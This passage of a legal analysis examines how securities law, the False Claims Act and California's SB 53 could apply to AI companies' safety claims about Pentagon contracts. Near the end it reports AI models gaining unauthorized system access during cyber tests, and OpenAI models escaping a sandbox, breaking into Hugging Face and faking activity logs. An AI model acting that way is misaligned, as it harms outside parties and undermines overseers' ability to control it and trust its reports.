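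## When the statement reaches investors: securities law

People who buy shares in an AI company have a stake in all its work, including its work for the Pentagon. A securities case therefore avoids the main difficulty in the consumer case, which is that ChatGPT users can't buy the model OpenAI described. The SEC can also seek a penalty for a first violation, whereas the FTC usually needs an earlier order. But securities law applies only if the misleading statement was connected to buying or selling a security, and some of its provisions require proof of what the speaker knew.

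### Three routes to liability

Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's general rule against fraud. The agency has to show that a company made a false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, and that the statement was material to a reasonable investor. It also has to show "scienter", meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, recklessly ignored the truth. The rule covers statements outside financial documents, and courts have applied it to press releases since the 1960s, when the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur played down a huge ore discovery in Canada.

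Investors can sue under the same rule, but they have to prove more. They must have bought or sold shares, relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Under a 1995 law, their complaint must also give specific facts that make a guilty state of mind at least as plausible as an innocent one. They normally can't demand the company's documents until a judge lets the case proceed. This is a serious obstacle when the contract is secret, because they need the documents to find those facts.

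Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, so a company can face a fraud case for misdescribing its military work even if it has no public shareholders. Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares, raised more than $700 million from private investors. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, the company falsely told them that the Pentagon had used its technology on the battlefield in Afghanistan and on medical evacuation helicopters. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled with the SEC and later went to prison for defrauding investors.

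Private investors are at a disadvantage in court because they have to prove that they actually relied on a company's statements. Judges presume that people who buy on a stock exchange relied on a company's public statements, because the market price reflects them. A large investor in OpenAI might struggle to prove reliance, because it could have asked to see the Pentagon contract and its purchase agreement may say that it relied on nothing outside that agreement.

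The second route, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, covers the registration statement that a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. If the statement contains a material error, or leaves out a material fact that SEC rules require, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving that it was dishonest or even careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares (underwriters) are also liable unless they investigated properly. Section 11 doesn't cover blog posts or private sales.

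Only the SEC can use the third route in practice. Two parts of Section 17(a) of the same law require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and they apply to both public and private offerings. The SEC most often uses the part that covers companies that obtained money through a misleading statement. It can also use a similar negligence provision against firms that manage other people's investments.

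### Funds that did not follow their own procedures

The SEC used the provision for investment managers in several cases about environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing. It had created a task force on climate and ESG claims in March 2021.

| Firm | What it told investors | What the SEC found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNY Mellon (2022) | All investments in certain funds had undergone an ESG quality review | The firm had not reviewed some of them, including 67 of one fund's 185 investments | $1.5 million |
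| Goldman Sachs Asset Management (2022) | It researched companies' ESG records as part of choosing investments | Staff often completed the required questionnaires after choosing the shares | $4 million |
| DWS (2023) | Its analysts followed a specific policy for weighing ESG factors | The firm had not properly put parts of the policy into practice | $19 million |
| Invesco (2024) | Between 70 and 94 percent of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated" | The figures included index-tracking funds that did not consider ESG factors | $17.5 million |

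The SEC (2022) found that BNY Mellon had "represented or implied" its claim in statements between July 2018 and September 2021. The statements appeared in fund prospectuses and written answers to requests for proposals, according to Nicodemus's *BNY Mellon fined $1.5M by SEC for misstatements on ESG mutual funds*. The penalty was the first the SEC had obtained from a money manager over ESG labels since creating the task force, according to Bloomberg Government's *BNY Mellon to Pay $1.5 Million to SEC for ESG Fund Labels* (2022).

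In the first three of these cases, the SEC compared a procedure the firm had described with records of what employees did, much as the FTC did with Uber's monitoring. It did not have to decide in any of the cases whether a portfolio was ethical.

Invesco made a slightly different mistake in having no written policy that defined "ESG integrated", so nobody could calculate the percentage properly. An AI company has the same problem if it tells investors that it excludes "mass domestic surveillance" but has no written definition of the term.

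The DWS investigation followed public accusations by Desiree Fixler, the firm's former head of sustainability. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An OpenAI employee could therefore have a financial reason to report a misleading statement, even if the Pentagon's use of the model was lawful. The whistleblower program does not authorize anyone to hand over classified documents.

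By September 2024 the SEC had disbanded the task force, saying its expertise had spread through the enforcement division. The Invesco case came two months later, so the work didn't stop at once. After the change of administration the agency lost much of its interest in the subject, and in March 2025 it stopped defending its own climate disclosure rule in court. But the legal basis for these cases hasn't changed, because the SEC never needed a special ESG law to bring them.

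### Vale's stability certificates

The task force's first case concerned a physical safeguard. In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Its owner, the mining company Vale, had told investors that all its dams were certified stable and that it followed the "strictest international practices" in evaluating them. According to the SEC (2022), Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016 and obtained many of the certificates by fraud.

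The certificates did exist, so an investor who asked only whether each dam had one would have been truthfully told yes. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, certified the dam in 2018 after calculating a safety factor of about 1.09, which meant the dam was only about 9 percent stronger than it needed to be to stay standing. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The SEC also alleged that Vale had removed auditors who threatened its ability to get certificates. Someone checking an AI company's outside assessment should therefore ask for the test results and whether the company dismissed an earlier assessor.

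Vale made these claims in sustainability reports, presentations and webinars as well as in its SEC filings, according to Sidley's *SEC Announces $55.9 Million Settlement* (2023). The SEC could connect the claims to the sale of securities because Vale raised more than $1 billion in US debt markets during the alleged deception. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Charges Vale with Securities Law Violations After Brumadinho Dam Collapse* notes that the charges were standard fraud claims under decades-old laws.

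Vale paid a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in disgorgement (the return of improper gains) and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). It neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. The SEC agreed not to oppose Vale's request to dismiss the allegations of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023). The SEC said it had evidence of manipulated audits and fraudulent certificates, but it still settled for claims that don't require intent.

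The payment was about 1.4 percent of the more than $4 billion in market value that Vale lost after the collapse, so it seems a weak deterrent. The SEC also acted only after a disaster that nobody could hide, which gave investigators in Brazil and the United States a reason to examine the company's files. But if analysts misused a model on a classified network, the public might never find out.

### Boeing's assurances about the 737 MAX

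Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight control software that could push the plane's nose down. The SEC (2022) said that after the first crash, Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew that MCAS posed an ongoing safety issue but reassured the public.

A month after the first crash, Boeing issued a press release that Muilenburg had edited and approved. It selectively highlighted facts from an official Indonesian report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance, according to *SEC Brings Action Against Boeing & Former CEO* (2022). The release called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" without mentioning that Boeing had already decided to redesign MCAS. After the second crash, Muilenburg said there had been no gap in the process of certifying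 the software, although the SEC found that he knew of contrary information.

Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to DW's *Boeing to pay $200 million over misleading info on 737 MAX*, the SEC said Boeing had "negligently violated the antifraud provisions". The agency obtained almost four times as much from Boeing as from Vale without accusing Boeing of intending to deceive anyone.

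The SEC treated Boeing's phrase "as safe as any airplane" as misleading, although it sounds like puffery, because Boeing knew of a specific, unresolved defect that made so broad a reassurance unreasonable. OpenAI's "we are confident that this cannot happen" would be open to the same criticism if its staff had already found that its classifiers missed searches of purchased data. Boeing settled, though, so no judge decided whether Boeing's phrase was too vague to mislead an investor.

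The negligence standard would suit an inquiry into OpenAI's post because the company wrote it quickly. An investigator would ask who compared the post with the signed contract before publication and whether that person had time to do it carefully. Altman's admission that the rush looked "sloppy" would help the SEC a little, although he did not say the post contained errors.

### SolarWinds and the page written for customers

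SolarWinds made Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence hackers inserted malicious code into Orion updates, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them before the attack became public in December 2020. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

Part of the case concerned a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds posted on its website in late 2017, mainly for customers. According to the statement, the company gave employees access only to the systems they needed and enforced strong passwords. The SEC alleged that employees routinely had administrator rights they didn't need and that one password was "solarwinds123".

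In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, dismissed most of the SEC's case but kept the fraud claim about the Security Statement. Anyone could read the statement, including investors, and it described specific practices that the SEC said the company had widely failed to follow for years. Security also mattered to investors because SolarWinds sold software to organizations that cared a great deal about it. The SEC had alleged enough about what Brown knew to suggest at least recklessness.

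The judge rejected similar claims about the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts because they mostly praised its commitment to security in general terms. OpenAI's account of the Pentagon agreement also appeared on a blog, but it is specific enough to be closer to the Security Statement than to those materials.

The SEC never proved its case. SolarWinds argued that it did follow the practices on the page and that the agency had mistaken isolated lapses for a general failure. In July 2025 the parties told the judge they had agreed in principle to settle. In November the SEC dropped the whole case, including the surviving claim. It cannot bring the case again, and SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing.

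The SEC cited only its discretion and said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its view of other cases. Its leadership had changed since it sued, and two of its Republican commissioners had earlier criticized related cases against other companies the hackers breached. The 2024 ruling is still useful to a plaintiff, but other judges don't have to follow it. It also establishes only that the SEC's allegations would amount to fraud if they were true.

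### AI washing

The SEC has also brought cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them over such claims. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had overstated how well its drive-through system could take orders without human help, but it did not fine the company.

The SEC has continued to bring such cases under the Trump administration. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app called Nate by telling private investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers entered most of the orders by hand.

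These companies exaggerated what their technology could do. OpenAI's two test claims are about what its technology will refuse to do or what a customer may not do with it. The evidence would therefore be different, but Rule 10b-5 does not distinguish between the two kinds of claim. The SEC's more practical difficulty would be showing that investors cared about the claims.

### What Anthropic told investors

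Among companies founded mainly to build advanced AI models, Anthropic was the first to answer these questions in its own prospectus. Its registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026, and the company priced its shares at $83 each that day (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026).

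Anthropic closed the sale two days later, after investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold shares to selected investors in a private placement, outside the public offering. Section 11 protects buyers in the public offering but not buyers in the private placement, even if both groups read the same sentence about safety.

Liability under Section 11 depends on what the registration statement said on 18 November. A first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on 26 October. On its cover, Anthropic says that its corporate structure is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". A court would probably treat that phrase like Cigna's code of ethics. But an investor can check the cover's statement that an independent trust can elect and remove the directors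 who make up a majority of the board.

The risk warnings in Anthropic's S-1 filing take up about 94 pages. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline". Anthropic also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protections in their contracts.

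Anthropic also presents its safety position as a financial risk. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a similar warning that government actions and attitudes could cost it revenue. Investors who bought the shares will therefore have trouble claiming that nobody told them about the consequences of keeping the two bans.

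Anthropic's statements about the bans themselves should instead be checked against the California ruling, which described how little control the company had over military use of Claude. If the prospectus gives investors the impression that Anthropic can detect or stop a forbidden use, it conflicts with that ruling. The company's lawyers should have compared the two documents, and any investor can too, since both are public.

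Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls it "an unusually candid warning". The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that to sound as much like a normal business as possible, the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

Both can be right, because a filing can mention an extreme risk and still make it sound remote. That is mostly a matter of emphasis, and courts are reluctant to punish a company for giving a warning too little weight. An investor would have a better case if Anthropic's internal estimates of a risk were much worse than the filing's description of it.

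### Whether warnings protect a company

A long list of risks gives a company only limited protection. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbor for predictions accompanied by meaningful warnings, but it excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It also limited the safe harbor to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so OpenAI can't use it for a blog post while it remains private. Both companies have to rely instead on a similar, older doctrine that judges developed.

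Under either version, a warning protects only statements about the future. "We expect our classifiers to catch most misuse" is a prediction, which a company can qualify by explaining how classifiers fail. But "We retain full discretion over our safety stack" describes the current contract. If another clause gives the Pentagon the final say, that statement is false, and a warning about the future doesn't protect it.

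A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 1996 a New York judge compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch when the Grand Canyon is a foot away. Facebook told investors for more than two years that someone might misuse its users' data, although it had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica's data came from such misuse. In July 2019 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle with the SEC.

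Facebook's shareholders sued over the same warnings, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in California let that part of their case proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without ruling. Other appeals courts have demanded less of companies, so the outcome could depend on where an investor sues.

Anthropic seems to have followed the stricter approach on at least one subject. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It described how one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and view someone's personal information. A generic warning that models "could" behave unexpectedly would have been a much weaker disclosure. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight,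 and an investor could challenge that statement if internal records contradicted it.

In SolarWinds, the court judged the company's warnings and assurances separately. Judge Engelmayer found that the company had warned investors clearly enough about the danger of a cyberattack and dismissed the SEC's claims about those warnings, but he let the agency proceed over the Security Statement. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could warn clearly about government misuse in a future prospectus and still be liable for saying that its contract already prevents such misuse.

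A company has a better defense if investors already knew the truth. The California ruling made Anthropic's limited view of military use public, so investors could hardly claim that a vaguer description in the prospectus had misled them. The defense works only if the correction was about as prominent and convincing as the misleading statement. A reference to "evolving government requirements" on page 60 of a prospectus would not correct a blog post in which the company answered "No" to a question about mass surveillance.

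Some companies worry that speaking openly about risk will help plaintiffs in court. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". This is probably true, since such statements help to prove what a company knew. But if a company knows about a risk and keeps quiet, its emails may contain the same evidence, and a jury is likely to think worse of the company.

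### OpenAI before it lists its shares

Section 11 won't apply to OpenAI until a public registration statement takes effect. In June 2026 the company said it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement and that listing "may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In September it ruled out going public that year, and Altman cited AI safety risks, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

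Until then, an investor or the SEC would have to use the rules for private sales. OpenAI was raising money from private investors in early 2026, so an investigator would look for the post's claims in its presentations to investors and its answers to their questions. If OpenAI repeated the claims there, the SEC could easily connect them to a sale of shares. Without such documents, OpenAI would argue that it wrote the post for the public and that nobody invested because of it.

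OpenAI would also argue that the contract was too small to matter. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, a tiny amount for a company that investors valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. But investors also care whether people keep using ChatGPT, and uninstalls rose sharply after the deal. If the post helped keep users, its accuracy affected far more revenue than the contract did.

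The SEC's best chance would be with the 28 February statement that the contract made the surveillance exclusion explicit. To prove fraud, it would need something like an email in which a lawyer warned that no clause said this. Mulligan's public mistake about purchased data suggests the company may have misunderstood its own contract, which would weaken a claim that it lied but strengthen a claim that it was negligent. The SEC would therefore do better with Section 17(a) than with Rule 10b-5, provided it could show that OpenAI obtained money by means of the statement. It generally has five years to seek a penalty, until the end of February 2031, which is two years longer than the FTC has to sue for refunds.

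The Model claim would be a weaker basis for an investor's suit. Some investors might have welcomed a model that refused less if that helped OpenAI win military contracts, and they would struggle to show that a misleading reassurance cost them money. Private companies also have no daily share price that could fall when a misleading statement is exposed.

If OpenAI went public, its listing could produce better evidence than any of these cases. Its underwriters could escape liability under Section 11 only by investigating the statements in the prospectus, so if those included the Surveillance claim, their lawyers would have good reason to ask for the Pentagon contract. These outsiders would have a strong financial reason to compare the claim with the contract, although they would need clearances to read any classified parts. If OpenAI made the claim on its blog but omitted or qualified it in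 the prospectus, readers would have reason to ask why.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI now belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in a public offering in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind. xAI's silence is therefore a little riskier than it was. Although *Macquarie* protects pure omissions under part of Rule 10b-5, Section 11 specifically covers facts that a company had to include in a registration statement and left out.

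SpaceX had to describe its main risks, but not every contract. Even an agreement worth the full $200 million would be about 0.01% of SpaceX's valuation. An investor would need to show that missing safeguards threatened something much larger, such as SpaceX's other government business. Anyone who bought in the June offering has one year to sue from when they should have discovered the problem, and cannot sue after June 2029.

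The other large contractors, including Google's parent company Alphabet, already file regular reports. Google's stated support for a "consensus" is probably too general for investors to sue over, but if an executive told analysts that the contract forbids domestic surveillance, investors could test that claim.

### Leaving out classified facts

SEC rules forbid companies to include classified information in their securities disclosures. Rule 171 under the Securities Act covers registration statements, prospectuses and any other documents used to sell securities. Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers annual reports and other regular filings.

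To leave information out of an SEC filing on secrecy grounds, a company must submit it to the responsible department before filing. It must then give the SEC the department's written statement that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. The company may rely on that statement to omit the information. For a Pentagon contract, the Pentagon would therefore have to put its position on secrecy in writing.

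Section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act exempts companies that cooperate with the government on national security from the requirements to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. The exemption applies only when a department head has given a specific written order under the president's authority. Each order expires after a year unless the department head renews it, and the intelligence committees in Congress receive an annual summary. Because the exemption covers only accounting duties, it is no defense to a charge of misleading investors under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11.

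None of these provisions permits a company to make a false statement. Suppose a classified annex to OpenAI's contract defined "surveillance" to exclude purchased data. Rule 171 would require OpenAI to leave the annex out of its prospectus, but not to claim that the contract rules out mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI could omit that claim, or say that the limit has exceptions it can't describe, without revealing anything secret.

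A half-truth is harder to judge if SEC rules require the company to discuss the subject. A company that depended heavily on Pentagon revenue would have to describe that dependence, and an accurate description might mislead if it left out a classified detail. The company would have a reasonable defense under Rule 171, which begins "Any requirement to the contrary notwithstanding". No court seems to have decided how far this defense extends. It should be much weaker for a voluntary assurance than for a required description, because the company could have avoided the problem by not giving the assurance.

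Defense contractors regularly tell investors about the consequences of secret work without revealing the work itself. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin announced a $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics program it did not identify. Shareholders sued within days, alleging that the company had misled them about its ability to manage such programs. An AI company could similarly tell investors that a customer has the right to switch off a safeguard, without naming the network or the task.

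Different rules apply to commercial secrets. A company usually has to file a contract publicly only if the contract is material and outside its ordinary business, or if the company depends on it substantially, so many Pentagon agreements would not have to be filed. When a company must file one, it may black out terms that it keeps confidential, but only if they are not material to investors. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a surveillance clause was immaterial after reassuring the public that the clause was there.

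## False statements to the government, and state laws on AI safety statements

If an AI company misleads the Pentagon about what it is buying, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss and rewards insiders who bring a case. The Act protects the government as a buyer, so it helps the public only when the government has been cheated too. California and New York have passed laws about what AI developers say about safety, but they wrote them with biological weapons and runaway models in mind, not surveillance.

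### What the False Claims Act requires

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or knowingly uses a false record or statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes recklessly ignoring the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove that anyone intended fraud. A claim is a request for money "whether under a contract or otherwise", so the act should also cover requests made under "other transaction" agreements.

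A company that loses the case pays a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,600 for each false claim, on top of the tripled loss. Each invoice can count as a claim, so three years of monthly bills could add about $1 million.

A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf. The complaint stays sealed while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the person who brought it usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered, or 25 to 30 percent if the department did not take over the case.

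The hardest element to prove is often materiality, which the Supreme Court explained in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, died of a seizure in 2009 after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents learned that few of the clinic's staff were licensed to provide the counseling it billed to Medicaid. The Court held unanimously that such bills can be half-truths, because a billing code for therapy implies that a qualified person provided it.

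But the Court also called the materiality standard "demanding". The government can't make a rule material just by labeling it a condition of payment. If officials pay a bill in full knowing that the supplier broke a rule, that is very strong evidence that the rule wasn't material. A case over an AI contract would therefore depend heavily on what the Pentagon knew about the model when it paid.

### Three cybersecurity settlements

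The closest precedents concern contractors that promised to protect their computer systems. Brian Markus, the former senior director of cybersecurity at the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued the company in 2015 after it fired him. He alleged that it had misrepresented its compliance with security rules to win contracts from the Pentagon and NASA. Aerojet answered that it had told the agencies it didn't fully comply. A judge let the case continue, partly because Aerojet might not have disclosed how far it fell short.

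The Justice Department declined to take over the case, so Markus pursued it himself. Aerojet settled for $9 million, about 0.4 percent of a year's revenue, on the second day of the trial in 2022. Markus received $2.61 million of the settlement.

In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's cybersecurity business, agreed to pay $8.4 million. According to the Justice Department, Raytheon had used an internal network that lacked the required security controls to do unclassified work on 29 Pentagon contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021, and had not written the required security plan. A former Raytheon director of engineering brought the case and received about $1.5 million.

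Two months later Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million. The Justice Department alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software and falsely claimed that the software met recognized security standards. The department said these claims were false whether or not a hacker broke in. Illumina denied the allegations. The former manager who sued received $1.9 million.

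All three companies settled, so no jury decided whether they had broken the law. Still, the cases suggest how someone could prove that an AI safeguard was missing without proving misuse. The government compared the control a company had promised with the one it had, and in each case it relied on an insider who could see the difference.

### When the Pentagon knows what it is buying

If OpenAI's contract required a classifier to screen every request on the classified network, and OpenAI billed in full for one that screened only half, that would be a plausible False Claims Act case. Charging for cleared engineers who weren't there would be another. Knowingly false statements in the performance briefings or risk forecasts promised in the 2025 agreements could also lead to liability if they affected payment.

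A misleading blog post doesn't necessarily defraud the government. If the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses and received one, it got what it paid for, whatever OpenAI told ChatGPT users. The act could even work against the public's expectations. If the disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause turned out to be binding, a company that secretly kept more refusals than the clause allowed would be cheating its customer.

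The act is even less useful for the Surveillance claim. The published limits restrict what the Pentagon may do, and if the Pentagon broke them, that would not make OpenAI's bills false. OpenAI could be liable only if it failed to provide something it owed the Pentagon in return, such as monitoring it had agreed to do.

The government also has considerable control over these cases. The Justice Department can take over a private suit and ask the court to dismiss it, and the Supreme Court held in 2023 that judges should nearly always grant such requests. The Pentagon could weaken a case by continuing to pay after it learned of the missing safeguard. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the Constitution doesn't allow private people to bring these suits. The government appealed, and other courts have disagreed with the ruling.

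A separate criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers deliberate lies to a federal agency even when no money is involved. It would apply to a false answer to a Pentagon contracting officer or an FTC investigator. For Congress, it mainly covers lies told in formal investigations by committees and other congressional bodies, so a false reply to a letter from one senator, like those Warren sent, might fall outside it.

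### California's ban on misleading safety statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, so it was in force when OpenAI published its post about the Pentagon. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning.

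Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They can largely choose what the plan says, but SB 53 makes it risky to misdescribe or ignore it.

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bans two kinds of misleading statements. No frontier developer may say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

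Neither ban mentions consumers or investors. California would have to show that a statement was material, but the law doesn't specify to whom, and it doesn't require a purchase. Unlike the FTC, California wouldn't have to connect the Pentagon post to anything ChatGPT users buy.

The bans exempt a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest executive who never checked the facts could still be liable. This standard is slightly more lenient than Section 5, under which good faith is no defense, and much stricter than the SEC's fraud rule.

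The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although one of the bans applies to smaller ones too. Lawmakers weakened this part of the bill late in the process. The amendments listed in a California State Assembly analysis include the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. One million dollars is trivial for OpenAI, but SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations, and a court might count repeated statements separately.

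A reader's comment under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The criticism is fair for interviews and blog posts, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing its risk assessments. If xAI meets the law's thresholds, its silence about its Pentagon contract would not excuse it from either requirement.

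### What SB 53 leaves of the two test claims

SB 53 does not cover the Surveillance claim, because tracking millions of Americans through purchased phone data does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

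SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion makes little difference to the Surveillance claim, because even illegal surveillance wouldn't meet the definition. It matters more for weapons. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in an attack that killed 60 people, the risk of that attack wouldn't count as catastrophic.

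Part of the Model claim survives. OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons, among other things, so its assurance about the Pentagon's model is partly a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers the Pentagon's lawful uses of the model, but not the danger that the model escapes control or that a disloyal employee uses it to design a pathogen. California would have a plausible case if OpenAI had removed its protections against those dangers and told the public otherwise, but probably not if it had only stopped the model from refusing to rank drone targets.

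SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts with" a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If OpenAI's framework required certain refusals in every deployment and its Pentagon contract prohibited them, OpenAI could argue that the contract excused it from following the framework.

However, the contract would not excuse a false statement. A clause that requires fewer refusals doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public that nothing has changed, and even a secrecy clause requires only silence. The contract would strictly conflict with the ban only if it required OpenAI to mislead people, which seems unlikely in a written contract.

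SB 53 could also produce evidence. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and making a model available to any third party for use counts as deploying it. If OpenAI retrained a model to refuse fewer requests from the Pentagon, it might therefore have to publish a report. It could redact details for national security, but it would have to keep the full version for five years and, as far as secrecy allowed, describe what kind of information it had removed and why.

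The weakness is that each large developer defines, in its own framework, how big a change must be to require a report. OpenAI might also claim that the requirement strictly conflicts with the contract. An investigator could start by asking whether OpenAI had prepared such a report for any model on the classified network and, if not, who decided that none was necessary.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

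The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* calls it the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it reached that level.

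OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for extra protections for models with high cybersecurity risk, including some meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

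OpenAI said its tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and thought they weren't ambiguous.

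The most important legal question is whether the safety report clarified the framework or changed it. A company may change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. If OpenAI only explained what the framework already meant, it has a good defense. If it narrowed the framework after the model had triggered it, a sentence in a safety report might not meet that requirement.

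SB 53's good-faith exception applies to statements, but the law separately penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, with no such exception. OpenAI could therefore owe a penalty even if it sincerely believed that it complied.

The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently working independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that at least these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached its highest risk level, but promised a technical report after a review. The breach doesn't prove the February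 allegation, because it involved newer models, but it makes OpenAI's original defense much harder to apply to those models.

No public enforcement action has followed the February complaint. The California attorney general's office told Fortune it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, but no suit under SB 53 appears to be public. His office seems to be preparing for more of this work. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that Bonta was building an AI accountability program while investigating sexualized images generated by xAI's chatbot.

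SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a state official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

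The text is more open to argument than that. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, and outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. California could have argued that this was reportable, but it would also have had to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

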